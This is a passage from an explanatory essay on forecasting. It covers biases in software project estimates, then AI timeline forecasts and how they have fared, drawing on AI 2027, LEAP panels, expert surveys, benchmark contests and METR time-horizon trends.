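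Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen describe a real case of the same effect. Of one project's 443 estimated tasks, 215 took less time than planned and 196 took more, yet the project overran by 15%, taking 3,130 hours against an estimate of 2,723. A task that takes ten times its 30-hour estimate adds 270 hours, while one that takes a tenth of that estimate saves only 27.

In 1979 Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky named the planning fallacy, the tendency to forecast a project by imagining how it will go while neglecting how long similar projects took. People usually imagine the project going well. Checklists help by reminding planners of work they would otherwise forget. Estimates were 10% too low on average for projects whose planners used checklists, against 38% for projects without them. But more detailed planning does not always help. Thinking through when and how each step will happen can make people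 more optimistic about the finish date, because they picture the steps without interruptions. Estimates for small tasks show no general bias, which suggests that the planning fallacy is far from universal.

A number that someone hears before making an estimate pulls the estimate towards it, an effect called anchoring. In one experiment, researchers told software professionals that a customer expected a job to take about 800, 40 or 4 hours, and told them to ignore that figure. Their median estimates were 300, 100 and 60 hours respectively, compared with 160 in a group that had seen no figure.

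A client's hoped-for date can have the same effect. In a field experiment, researchers paid software companies to estimate real work and told some of them that it should be finished three weeks after it began. Those companies gave lower estimates of the effort, although a shorter schedule normally requires more people and therefore more coordination. A Norwegian public agency announced a budget of €25 million when it invited bids for a software project, and the bids came in near that figure. The project eventually cost about €80 million, and the agency cancelled it. Jørgensen concludes that no method reliably removes an anchor's influence once people have seen it, so the best defence is to keep the hoped-for date from the forecaster.

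Clients who choose the lowest bid can create overruns even when forecasters have no bias. Suppose ten equally capable companies estimate the same job, and their errors are typically about 20% and as likely to be too high as too low. The lowest estimate will on average be about a quarter below the true cost. A client who always chooses the lowest bid will see an average overrun of more than a third, and may conclude that the whole industry is optimistic. Economists call this selection effect the winner's curse.

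Evidence from software supports this explanation. Jørgensen found that underestimation is especially common where companies compete on price. In-house work showed no such tendency, and sometimes the opposite. In an experiment with 35 companies bidding for the same project, the 17 that had taken part in a preliminary study, and so knew more about the work, bid 70% more on average than the others. A low bid can therefore reflect ignorance of the work, but it does not always. When researchers hired seven companies to build the same system, the lowest bidder, at 18% of the median estimate, proved the most competent and delivered on time.

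The same selection affects which projects begin. Managers are more likely to approve a project that looks quick and cheap, and nobody learns how long the rejected ones would have taken. A record of completed projects therefore contains too many optimistic forecasts, even if the full set of forecasts was unbiased.

A software project's requirements may change after the estimate is made. One project in Grimstad and colleagues' study overran by 50%, but by only 10% after they adjusted for functions the customer had added, which implies it delivered about 36% more than planned. Several other projects grew or shrank by more than 10%, and adjusting for this usually made the original estimates look more accurate.

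Unclear scope has been a problem since at least 1959, when the computer scientist Andrew Booth told a conference that users "do not know what they wish to do". To clarify the scope before estimating, the Ukrainian company Kultrix builds a clickable prototype, which coding agents have made cheap to build, and asks the client to check it. Its estimates are much closer to the actual times than those in most other records, and its owner credits the prototypes. One small company's results cannot establish the cause, but they are what one would expect if unclear scope causes much of the error in estimates.

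### Whether uncertainty shrinks along the way

Managers commonly expect forecasts to improve as a project goes on. Barry Boehm, a pioneer of software cost models, drew this idea as a funnel in 1981, and Steve McConnell later popularised it as the cone of uncertainty. At the start, an estimate may be too high or too low by a factor of four. The range narrows as the team settles the requirements and design.

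*The Cone of Uncertainty*, from McConnell's company Construx, applies the cone's range either to the cost of a fixed set of features or to the number of features a team can deliver with a fixed amount of effort or time. On this account, fixing the date shifts the uncertainty to the scope.

Boehm based the funnel on his own judgment rather than data. Laurent Bossavit's chapter, also called *The Cone of Uncertainty*, traces it to a footnote in which Boehm said he set the ranges "subjectively", as limits that should hold 80% of the time. A 1990 paper described the funnel as empirically validated, and McConnell then cited that paper as research. Bossavit also points out that the funnel is symmetrical, although software projects are late much more often than early.

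In *Schedule estimation and uncertainty surrounding the cone of uncertainty*, Little (2006) tested the cone, the idea that estimates become more accurate as a project proceeds, on projects at Landmark Graphics, a software company in Houston. The accuracy of duration estimates followed a lognormal distribution, and the range of uncertainty stayed nearly the same throughout the projects. McConnell replied that the cone shows the best case and that a "cloud" of uncertainty can surround estimates until the end. That defence makes the cone harder to refute but less useful, since it no longer predicts how accurate an estimate will be at a given stage.

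Part of the cone would appear on a chart even if forecasters learned nothing. Shape of Code's *Multiple estimates for the same project* (2021), a reanalysis of 882 estimates from 121 Landmark projects, explains why. An estimate of the total cannot be lower than the work already done, so

actual ÷ estimate ≤ 1 ÷ (share of the project complete).

A project that has used 80% of its eventual time can exceed a new estimate by at most 25%, because the estimate must include the time already spent. Suppose that a project will really take 100 days and that the team always misjudges the remaining work by up to a factor of two. Its estimates of the total could range from 50 to 200 days at the start, from 75 to 150 at the halfway point and from 95 to 110 on day 90, narrowing only because less work remains.

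Landmark's data cover only completed projects, and the cancelled ones probably included some of the worst forecasts. The data weaken the claim that uncertainty always narrows, but because they come from a single company, they don't show how it behaves elsewhere.

### How projects trade scope for time

A project that meets its deadline may still have missed its forecast. Grimstad and colleagues describe a project with about 40 people, changes to five existing systems and a launch date the customer would not move. Work on one system fell two weeks behind, which delayed everything else. The team delivered every function on the promised day, but only by cutting back on testing. A survey would have recorded no schedule overrun, although the project would have been late if the team had tested as planned.

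When a team cuts features to finish sooner, the delay this hides is easy to estimate. If a project takes 1 + s times its planned duration and delivers a fraction f of its scope, the full scope would have taken (1 + s)/f times the planned duration at the same pace. A project that finishes 10% late with 80% of its features would therefore have finished about 38% late with all of them, since 1.1/0.8 = 1.375. This assumes that the missing features are as hard as the others. If the team dropped the hardest ones, the full delay would have been larger.

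Few surveys measure what projects left out. In Moløkken and Jørgensen's review, managers in one survey said 72% of users were satisfied with the functions they received, while Standish reported that only 7.3% of projects delivered everything originally specified. These figures are not directly comparable, since users may be satisfied without features they never needed. The average overrun of about 30% should therefore be read as the error that remained after teams added or removed an unknown amount of work.

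Managers can also add people to protect a date, but larger teams need more coordination. *Time Predictions* describes an experiment in which two-person teams needed 36 minutes of combined work to build a Lego model and four-person teams needed 53. If everyone worked throughout, doubling the team shortened the job only from 18 minutes to about 13. Both the smaller and larger teams had underestimated the work, the larger ones by more.

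Staffing and interruptions make the delivery date uncertain even when the amount of work is known. A dataset released in 2026 records 679,904 tasks from 1,211 software projects, most of them probably for the US Department of Defense. Shape of Code found that projects with the same total working hours differed about tenfold in the number of days from start to finish.

Forecasts also influence the work they predict. One study of software teams found that productivity rose when clients negotiated the teams' estimates down by up to 20%, but tended to fall when the cuts went deeper. In an experiment, programmers made more errors when given an estimate 40% below what their past work suggested. When one company paid project leaders a bonus for accurate forecasts, they raised their estimates and used up the extra time. Accuracy improved greatly, but productivity fell, and the company soon dropped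 the bonus.

### How often projects meet every target

Teams can protect one target by giving up another, so the most demanding test is whether they meet several at once. Bent Flyvbjerg of Oxford University has collected the results of thousands of large projects. He and Dan Gardner report in *How Big Things Get Done* (2023) that 8.5% of them met their targets for both cost and time. Only 0.5% also delivered the promised benefits, or about one in 17 of the projects that met the first two targets.

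These success rates come from a database of many kinds of project, so they are not rates for software. *Stochastic Data for Project Planning* (2024) reports average cost overruns of 238% for nuclear waste projects, 158% for the Olympic Games and 1% for solar power. A single rate for the whole database therefore depends heavily on how many projects of each kind it contains.

Benefits are also different from scope. A railway line can deliver its full scope, opening with every planned station, and still attract only half the expected passengers. The two percentages also don't measure how large the misses were. The 8.5% excludes both a project that ran slightly over budget and a nuclear waste site that cost more than three times its estimate.

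## The case for fixing the capability and forecasting the date

A software team can drop features to meet a deadline and still record a success. Forecasting the date for a fixed capability prevents this, because only the date can change. Planners who prefer this kind of forecast argue that it suits AI well, since many of their decisions depend on whether AI has crossed a particular threshold.

### Decisions that turn on a threshold

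The AI Futures Project, the research group behind *AI 2027*, forecasts several such thresholds. One is the automated coder, which arrives when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. A harder one is the superhuman AI researcher, which arrives when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. Companies could then use AI to speed up the development of AI, so a government that wants safeguards in place by then needs to know how long it has.

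A forecast of the capability level on a given date doesn't by itself show when an automated coder will arrive. If a forecaster expects a time horizon of 500 hours at the end of 2028, a government would still have to know what horizon an automated coder needs. In August 2026, the AI Futures Project was unsure whether any finite horizon would be enough.

Dates also put different kinds of evidence on a common scale. The group estimates the arrival of the automated coder from time horizons, AI company revenue and coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. The uplift calculation is the simplest. Daniel Kokotajlo put the current uplift at 2 and guessed that an automated coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. The extra speed, uplift minus one, therefore had to grow from 1 to 19, or about 4.2 doublings. At five months per doubling, that takes 21 months and gives a date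 of May 2028. Starting from 1.04, roughly the lowest current uplift Kokotajlo thought plausible, would require 8.9 doublings and give a date of spring 2030.

A date forecast is most useful to a planner as a full distribution. Brendan Halstead, another member of the group, gave the automated coder a 60% chance of arriving by January 2030 and an 80% chance by January 2035. Halstead had lowered both figures, from 70% and nearly 90%, to allow for things the group's model leaves out. On this forecast, a safeguard that takes until January 2030 to build has a 60% chance of being late. The forecast also leaves a 20% chance that the automated coder will not exist by January 2035, which matters to anyone deciding whether to begin a long project.

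### How earlier dates have fared

In 2022, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together 169 subject experts and superforecasters (generalists with very good forecasting records). One question asked what year AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad. AI systems reached gold-medal standard in July 2025. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, superforecasters had given that outcome a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%.

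Those percentages were converted from years, because the question asked for a year. The institute's summary charts the forecast years and gives the percentages but doesn't explain the conversion. The usual method is to draw a curve through the dates each person gave at several probabilities, then read off the probability at the date of the event.

The choice of curve can matter a lot for an event this early. Suppose a forecaster in 2022 gave a 25% chance of gold within 8 years and a 50% chance within 13. A bell curve through those two points gives a 9% chance of gold within three years, while a lognormal curve gives 2%. That difference is about as large as the one between the experts and the superforecasters. Comparing the two groups is still informative if the institute treated both the same way, but the exact percentages are less reliable than their decimal places suggest.

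Both groups expected gold much later than it came. Taken at face value, their forecasts have Brier scores of about 0.95 and 0.84, far worse than the 0.25 from always answering 50%. One bad score could be bad luck, since events to which a well-calibrated forecaster assigns a 2.3% chance still happen about once in 43 times. But the same people also underestimated AI on three benchmarks, so luck is a weak explanation. They also expected green hydrogen to be much cheaper by 2024 than it was, so they weren't pessimistic about all technology.

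AI researchers have also changed their predicted dates by many years. Müller and Bostrom's *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2016) reported that experts typically gave even odds of high-level machine intelligence by 2040–2050 and a 90% chance by 2075. In the larger surveys by Grace and colleagues, the median date for machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people was 2060 in the 2022 survey and 2047 in the 2023 survey. Sarma and colleagues point out that this 13-year shift took one year. The expected wait from the time of the survey fell from 38 years to 24.

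Part of that change may come from who answered. The 2022 survey drew on researchers who had published at two conferences, while the 2023 survey drew on six publication venues and had nearly four times as many respondents. ChatGPT was also released between the two surveys and probably changed some researchers' minds.

The survey team ran another edition in 2024 (AI Impacts, *FAQ*), and Todd (2026) reports one of its results in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. In December 2024, the survey asked more than 1,000 researchers when AI would solve an open mathematical problem comparable to a Millennium Prize problem, and their median answer was about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one, on the equations of fluid flow. Todd had given this only a 7% chance of happening by December 2027.

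The leaders of AI companies erred in the other direction, but by less. In Todd's review of the 18 months to October 2026, things they said would happen in six months took six to 18 months. Each of their forecasts fixed both a capability and a date, and a reader who had treated the date as the early end of a range would have judged the timing well.

Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, who leads much of the AI Futures Project's modelling, have revised their dates in both directions. In April 2025, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) described a world in which superhuman AI arrives in 2027. By the end of that year, Lifland's median for the automated coder alone was early 2032, more than two years later than Kokotajlo's. In April 2026, Kokotajlo and colleagues moved both medians earlier, Lifland's to mid-2030, because coding agents had improved faster than they expected.

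In August, the group's forecast dates moved only slightly earlier, and its confidence grew because methods based on time horizons, revenue and uplift gave similar dates. Kokotajlo took this agreement as a reason to trust the result. But the group had chosen the inputs for all three methods and acknowledged that its existing views might have influenced those choices, so the methods could share the same assumptions and agree on a wrong date.

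Less than three months later, Lifland and colleagues concluded from METR's estimates that AI had made AI progress about 1.7 times as fast as its historical rate. Even their most aggressive August distribution had given less than a 4% chance to a speed-up that large by November. The estimated speed-up was their main evidence for moving the superhuman AI researcher to 2027. That date was at least two and a half years earlier than the one Lifland had given in April for an easier milestone.

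Forecasters should change their dates when they learn something new, so frequent revision is not a fault in itself. The group's dates moved later in 2025 and then earlier in 2026. Revisions that always go the same way are more worrying, because a forecaster who could see the pattern should have made the whole change at once. The dates in the researchers' surveys moved earlier in 2023, and the mathematics result suggests that the 2024 answers were still far too late on at least one milestone.

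Short-term accuracy has so far been little help in choosing between early and late dates. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compared the 2025 forecasts of people who expected human-level AI by 2030 with those of people who expected it later. The second group was very slightly more accurate, but the difference was not statistically significant. Both groups may expect similar benchmark scores for a year or two and disagree about what happens afterwards.

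### Where the dates stand now

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) regularly surveys AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public about the future of AI. In April and May 2026 it asked when most of its panellists would agree that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. It defined AGI as AI that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the human's cost. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert gave an 80% chance of such agreement before 2100. If it did happen by then, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047.

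In November 2026, Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast on AI, wrote in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that AI would match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. Earlier that year, he had expected superintelligence to take most of a decade or longer. He cited the speed of progress in mathematics as a major reason for the change. In a debate Patel published on 27 November, the researcher Ege Erdil gave a median of 2040 for full automation.

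| Forecaster | Milestone | Median date | Other points on the distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2047 | 20% by 2031, 80% by 2110 |
| LEAP experts, spring 2026 | Most of the panel agrees that AGI exists | 2050, if before 2100 | 25% by 2039, 75% by 2065, on the same condition |
| Halstead, August 2026 | Automated coder | Before 2030 | 60% by January 2030, 80% by January 2035 |
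| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks | Not given as one date | 35–65% before 2028, depending on the forecaster |
| Erdil, November 2026 | Full automation | 2040 | 20% chance, before 2029, of an intelligence explosion that yields AI better than any human expert |

Some of the spread in dates comes from forecasters using different milestones. Full automation requires much more than an automated coder, and most of a panel may not agree that AGI exists until years after it does. But Erdil and the AI Futures Project disagree even about similar events. Erdil gave one such event a 20% chance of happening before 2029, while Lifland and colleagues gave a similar one a 35–65% chance of happening before 2028.

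These dates come with conditions that are easy to miss. LEAP's median of 2050 applies only to the 80% of futures in which AGI arrives before 2100, so the overall chance of AGI by 2050 is nearer 40%. The overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 62.5%, which happens in about 2057 if the conditional chance rises steadily between 2050 and 2065. This estimate is approximate because LEAP took each median across the panel separately.

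In August 2026 the AI Futures Project also clarified that its dates now assume development goes as fast as is technically feasible, with no deliberate slowdown. Its earlier forecasts had left this unclear. A government considering a slowdown needs exactly these dates, but someone planning a career also needs to allow for a possible slowdown.

LEAP also asked when a model would reach an 80% time horizon of eight hours. The median expert said 2030, the median superforecaster 2028 and the median member of the public 2037. Naam's converted estimate implies that the best models had passed eight hours by September 2026. Todd, writing in October, thought models were on track to reach six hours by the end of the year. Even from Todd's lower figure, a four-month doubling time would bring them to eight hours by about February 2027, well before all three medians.

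### What a median date leaves out

These misses look worst when each forecast is a single year. A distribution over AI arrival dates usually has a long tail of later dates, so the most likely year, the median and the average can be far apart. *AI 2027* took its title from its authors' most likely year. In November 2025 they added a note saying that they didn't know when AGI would arrive and that their medians had been somewhat later.

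Kokotajlo's distribution in early 2026 shows how much the choice matters. For AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, the most likely year was 2028 and the median was 2030. Yet Kokotajlo gave only a 27% chance of arrival by 2028, and more than a 10% chance of arrival after 2050. By American presidential term, the probabilities were 28% for the current term, 35% for the next, 13% for the one after and 24% for all later ones. Someone told only "2030" would probably prepare for arrival in the next term and neglect the 65% chance that it comes in another.

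Survey organisers also have to combine many people's distributions into one. In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Adamczewski (2024) reanalysed the 2023 survey to see how much the result depended on choices made after the respondents had finished. The survey had asked about automating all tasks and about automating all occupations. These milestones are nearly identical, but their median dates were decades apart. Adamczewski pooled the answers to both questions and, for each year, took the median of the respondents' probabilities instead of the average, which the survey team had used.

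| Analysis of the 2023 answers | 20% chance by | 50% chance by | 80% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey team's method, all tasks | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| Survey team's method, all occupations | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Adamczewski, both pooled | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

The same answers can therefore yield a headline date of 2047, 2073 or 2110. Adamczewski doesn't claim that the pooled version is clearly right, and has very low confidence that the median is a better way to combine forecasts than the average. Averaging the years themselves would be useless because a few enormous answers distort the result. Respondents gave a median wait of 70 years for a 50% chance of automating all occupations, but the average was 784,000 years.

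A combined curve also hides disagreement. A quarter of the experts put the chance of automation by 2048 below 1%, and another quarter put it above 60%. Many respondents put the chance of automating all occupations by the end of the century close to 0% and many others put it close to 100%, so a combined figure of 50% would describe a view that hardly anyone held.

Adamczewski also checked the curves that the survey team had fitted to each person's three answers. Each curve had only two adjustable numbers, so it generally couldn't pass through all three points. One respondent gave a 90% chance of the milestone within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave 99.98%. Such errors mostly cancelled out in the combined result, but they would matter to anyone using the curves to find one person's chance of a very early or very late arrival.

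Adamczewski advises giving at least two points, as in "unlikely (20%) by 2048, but probable (80%) by 2103". This also makes revisions easier to judge. The 13-year move from 2060 to 2047 is small compared with the 79 years between the 20% and 80% dates in the 2023 survey, though it looks dramatic when the forecast is given as a single year.

### Whether a wide distribution can guide action

A critic may reply that a forecast running from 2031 to 2110 is useless for writing a budget. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes "extreme planning challenges" for policymakers if AI research begins to accelerate itself. It cites a pilot study that asked how likely it was that, within the next few years, AI would progress as much in two years as it did from 2018 to 2024. The median AI forecasting expert said 20% and the median superforecaster said 8%. Those answers leave governments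 with two very different futures to plan for.

But many decisions require only one number from the distribution, the chance that the capability arrives before preparations are complete. Suppose that preparing costs C, that being caught unprepared costs L and that preparation prevents the whole loss. If p is the chance of arrival before the deadline, preparing is worthwhile when

p × L > C.

This rule doesn't use the median date. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave a 1% chance, and experts a 9% chance, that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. If the loss is 200 times the cost of preparing, p only has to exceed 0.5%, so both groups should prepare, and so should Lifland and colleagues, whose estimates are 35–65%. If the loss is 20 times the cost, the threshold is 5% and the superforecasters should not prepare. If it is twice the cost, the threshold is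 50% and members of the AI Futures Project would disagree about whether to prepare. A wide distribution can therefore settle the decision when the loss is much larger than the cost of preparing, and the argument over dates matters most when the two are closer.

The same distribution helps in evaluating projects that take a long time to produce results, such as founding a research field or training a new profession. LEAP's figures imply about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039, so a project that would produce results in that year, and that AGI would make worthless, keeps 80% of its expected value. Halstead's forecast implies an 80% chance of an automated coder by January 2035, so a project that would produce results then, and that an automated coder would make worthless, keeps only 20%. Its results would have to be five times as valuable to match those of a project that produces them immediately.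 A funder who is unsure which forecast to believe has reason to support some quick projects and some slow ones.

A wide range of possible dates doesn't justify planning around whichever one is convenient. A mayor who hears that a nearby volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year can't plan as if it won't erupt. Waiting for experts to agree may not help either, because the range can widen as evidence comes in. A member of the AI Futures Project explained that if AI progress turned out slower than expected, the group might become less sure of the date, because more of the probability would move to later years, where slower growth in computing power and staff spreads it out.

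Planners can avoid much of the difficulty by tying their actions to a capability. A law might require outside testing from 2030, or once any model passes a stated level on a stated test. The fixed date would be too late if AI moves quickly and a needless expense if it moves slowly, while the capability threshold adjusts to either pace. The main practical reason to fix the capability in a forecast is that the law can then use the same threshold.

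Choosing a trigger still requires a forecast, because preparations take time and the trigger has to come early enough to finish them. Suppose that a safeguard takes 18 months to build and has to be ready before AI has a time horizon of 160 hours, roughly a month of work. If the horizon doubles every six months, it will double three times while the safeguard is being built, so building has to start when the horizon reaches 20 hours. If it doubles every three months, it will double six times, and building has to start at two and a half hours. If a government chose the 20-hour trigger and the horizon then doubled every three months, the safeguard would be only half built when the horizon reached 160 hours.

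Evaluators must also be able to measure the trigger. METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 extended far to either side of 20 hours, so nobody could have said with confidence whether that model had passed the trigger. A cautious government could act as soon as the upper end of the interval passed the trigger, and accept that it would sometimes start too early.

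## The case for fixing the date and forecasting the capability

A government that plans to act when AI passes a set capability level also faces a level question, because it has to judge how close AI will be to that level at the next budget or review. Supporters of level questions argue that forecasters improve only by checking their answers, and that these questions let them check soon and often.

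### Answers on a known day

A question about the best benchmark score at the end of December can be answered then, whether progress was fast, slow or absent. If progress stalls for good, the answer is a low score, whereas a question about when models will reach a given higher score never closes.

The forecaster also learns the size of a miss immediately. Someone who forecast 60% and sees 73% was 13 points too low, and can work out why while they still remember their reasoning.

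Questions that resolve quickly matter because checking a forecaster's calibration takes many outcomes. It takes about 30 independent outcomes to distinguish a forecaster whose 80% intervals are right 80% of the time from one whose intervals are right only 60% of the time. Five benchmark questions a year would supply 30 outcomes in six years, and five a quarter would supply them in 18 months. The wait would be longer in practice because benchmark scores tend to rise together, so the outcomes aren't fully independent.

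Many software teams fix the date too. Ubuntu, a free operating system, normally has a new version every April and October, and features that aren't ready wait for the next one. Users know when the release will come but not exactly what will be in it. The comparison with AI is only partial, because a software team meets its date by choosing what to leave out. An AI forecaster can't make that choice, and fixing the date only moves the error into the capability level, as the tolerance formula implies.

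### The 2025 survey

The most encouraging results come from a survey that AI Digest, a website about AI developments, opened in late 2024. It asked people to forecast the state of AI at the end of 2025, and 421 responded. According to Epoch AI, most respondents had some experience in AI, usually five years or less, and half expected that by 2030 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people.

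| Benchmark | Tasks | Starting score | Median forecast | Outcome | 80% intervals that contained the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | Open-ended machine-learning problems | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 86.6% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Real bugs in Python software | 55% (71.7% after o3) | 88% | 80.9% | 87.0% |
| Cybench | Professional cybersecurity contests | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70.0% |
| OSWorld | Simple computer use | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 85.8% |
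| FrontierMath | Extremely hard mathematics problems | 2% (24% after o3) | 40% | 40.7% | 76.5% |

On RE-Bench, a score of 0 matches the code the AI is given and a score of 1 matches a human expert's solution. OpenAI's announcement of o3, a model trained to reason at length before answering, raised two of the starting scores while the survey was open.

The median forecast was almost exactly right on RE-Bench and FrontierMath, 7 points too high on SWE-bench Verified, 13 points too low on OSWorld, and 20 points too low on Cybench. On average, 81% of the 80% intervals contained the outcome, whereas software estimates given as intervals typically do so 50–70% of the time. But fewer than four in ten respondents gave an interval, and those who did may have been the more careful ones. The 13-point error on OSWorld may be out of date, since Epoch AI later raised that outcome from 66.3%.

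The near-perfect median on FrontierMath was partly luck. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* ranks 413 people, of whom 138 answered before o3 and 275 after. The first group's median was about 30% below the eventual score and the second's was about 10% above it, so the combined median fell in between. The starting score of 24% was also OpenAI's own measurement, while the outcome came from Epoch AI, whose best result for o3 was only 18.7%.

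A question about the best reported score on a benchmark by a fixed date depends partly on what companies choose to report. Some respondents expected AI companies to withhold high scores on Cybench, a hacking test, because publishing them would bring scrutiny, but companies published them. Such a question also resolves on schedule only if someone runs the test in time. The RE-Bench outcome rests on Gemini 3 Pro's results on five of the seven tasks, and Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2 might have scored higher if someone had tested them.

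Respondents did much worse at forecasting revenue. They forecast that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI would together have annualised revenue (one month's revenue times 12) of $16 billion at the end of 2025, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. Only 58% of the respondents' 80% intervals contained the actual figure.

Part of that miss came from an outdated starting figure. The survey used a revenue baseline of $4.7 billion, taken from an August figure for OpenAI, but by December 2024 revenue was about $6.4 billion. The forecast was too low by a factor of 1.9. The outdated baseline accounts for a factor of about 1.36. Underestimated growth accounts for about 1.4, because respondents expected revenue to grow by a factor of 3.4 and it grew by about 4.8. The two errors therefore contributed almost equally.

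Cotra, who came third in the survey, drew on such results when forecasting 2026. In January 2026, Cotra wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that the forecasts for 2025 had been somewhat too high on benchmarks and much too low on revenue. For the end of 2026, Cotra forecast annualised revenue of $110 billion, with a 60% interval from $60 billion to $300 billion. For the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines 37 benchmarks into one number, Cotra simply extrapolated the trend. The top score was 154 and had been rising by 15.5 points a year, so the median forecast was 169.

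AI Digest and the AI Futures Project ran the survey again for 2026 and closed it on 25 January. Its questions cover the whole year, so final grades won't be available until the year ends.

### Contests that went badly

Other forecasters answering level questions have missed by far more. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a statistician at the University of California, Berkeley, ran a forecasting contest on MATH, a benchmark of problems from school mathematics competitions. The best score was then about 7%. The forecasters' median for June 2022 was about 13%, but the actual score was just over 50%. They had expected a score like that in 2025, so their forecast was 37 points too low and three years too late.

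The tournament held in 2022, whose forecasts about the Mathematical Olympiad were far too late, also asked about three benchmarks. The Forecasting Research Institute reports the probabilities that participants had given to the scores AI actually achieved:

| Benchmark | Tasks | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | Competition mathematics | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU | Multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
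| QuALITY | Questions about long passages of text | 43.5% | 20.1% |

If these are the chances of a score at least as high as the actual one, a forecast centred on the actual score would have given 50%. Both groups gave lower chances than that on all three benchmarks, and the superforecasters, who had better general forecasting records, gave lower chances still.

Forecasts for 2026 have run into the same problem. In late 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked LEAP, a panel it surveys regularly, to forecast the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a test of difficult programming problems. The median expert forecast was 14% for 2026 and 33% for the end of 2030. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. However, a commenter pointed out that the set had only 15 problems, which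 makes the scale coarse. GPT-5.2 had solved five, and the median expert had in effect forecast two for 2026.

In April and May 2026, LEAP asked forecasters to predict the longest 80% time horizon at the end of the year. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and the median forecasts were 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. The Forecasting Research Institute notes that on 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. If Naam's converted figure of 26.7 hours for September is right, the experts' median was too low by a factor of nearly eight, or nearly three doublings, with four months of the year left.

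### Why 2025 went better

The 2025 survey's forecasts were for only about a year ahead, while the tournament's benchmark questions took up to three years to settle. That must explain some of the difference, since errors in level grow with time. But a short wait isn't enough to make a level forecast accurate. Steinhardt's forecasters looked less than a year ahead and missed by 37 points, and LEAP's programming forecast failed within weeks.

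The respondents also differed. AI Digest found its forecasters through social media and a newsletter, and they expected fast progress, which improves accuracy when progress is fast. Within the survey, however, those who expected human-level AI soon were no more accurate than the others.

Timing probably mattered more. The Forecasting Research Institute records that the tournament's participants stopped updating their forecasts on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Two-thirds of the ranked respondents to the 2025 survey answered after one of the biggest surprises, o3's demonstration of what reasoning training could do. Their FrontierMath forecasts were more accurate than those of respondents who answered earlier. There have been too few contests to separate timing from the other causes with much confidence.

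### Extending the trend

The simplest way to answer a level question is to continue the past trend. Across the tournament's 38 resolved questions, individual forecasters failed to beat either this rule or one that assumed no change. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There was weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule, but none that it beat the trend rule.

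The 38 questions also covered subjects such as nuclear weapons and renewable energy, and many concerned unlikely events or slow-moving quantities, which suit simple rules. The result therefore doesn't show that extrapolation beats people at forecasting AI, but it does suggest that forecasters should have a good reason to depart from the trend. Epoch AI's writer had such a reason for FrontierMath, because about three-quarters of its problems are at undergraduate or graduate level. A score of 75% seemed reasonable, but the actual score was 40.7%.

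Extrapolation also requires choosing a trend. At METR's original doubling time of seven months, time horizons grow by a factor of 3.3 a year. The title of a LessWrong post, *METR time horizons now 10x year*, gives a faster rate, and the two forecasts differ by a factor of three after one year. The forecast also depends on the choice of measure. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress sped up around the arrival of reasoning models, but a single straight line best fit one of its four measures, which was built from a machine-learning test called WeirdML.

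A trend in the best score can also hide different trends at different companies. The blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI's rate of improvement on the Epoch Capabilities Index roughly doubled in 2024, while Anthropic's doubled only in late 2025. If Anthropic sped up because it benefited later from the same reasoning methods as OpenAI, a forecaster shouldn't expect the pace to keep doubling. If it sped up because AI coding agents were accelerating its research, the pace might keep rising.

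Some forecasters extrapolate the causes of progress instead. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) links the growth of time horizons to the growth of training compute. Within two families of open models, the logarithm of the horizon rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of training compute. On this theory, slower growth in compute would slow the growth of horizons, a change that a plain trend line cannot predict.

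### Levelling off or speeding up

The levelling curve that Ge and colleagues fitted to METR's data is a direct test of extrapolation. It fitted the horizons more closely than METR's exponential, with a mean squared error of 27 against 340. But that comparison favours the levelling curve, because Ge and colleagues minimised the error in raw horizon times, where the newest models count most, while METR fitted the logarithms of those times. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is unfair and offer their curve as an alternative to METR's rather than a refutation of it.

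An S-shaped curve of this kind is halfway to its ceiling at its turning point, which Ge and colleagues put in June 2025. The best model then, OpenAI's o3, had a 50% horizon of about an hour and a half, which suggests a ceiling near three hours. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was higher than that, though its confidence interval extended below three hours. The whole confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 was above the ceiling.

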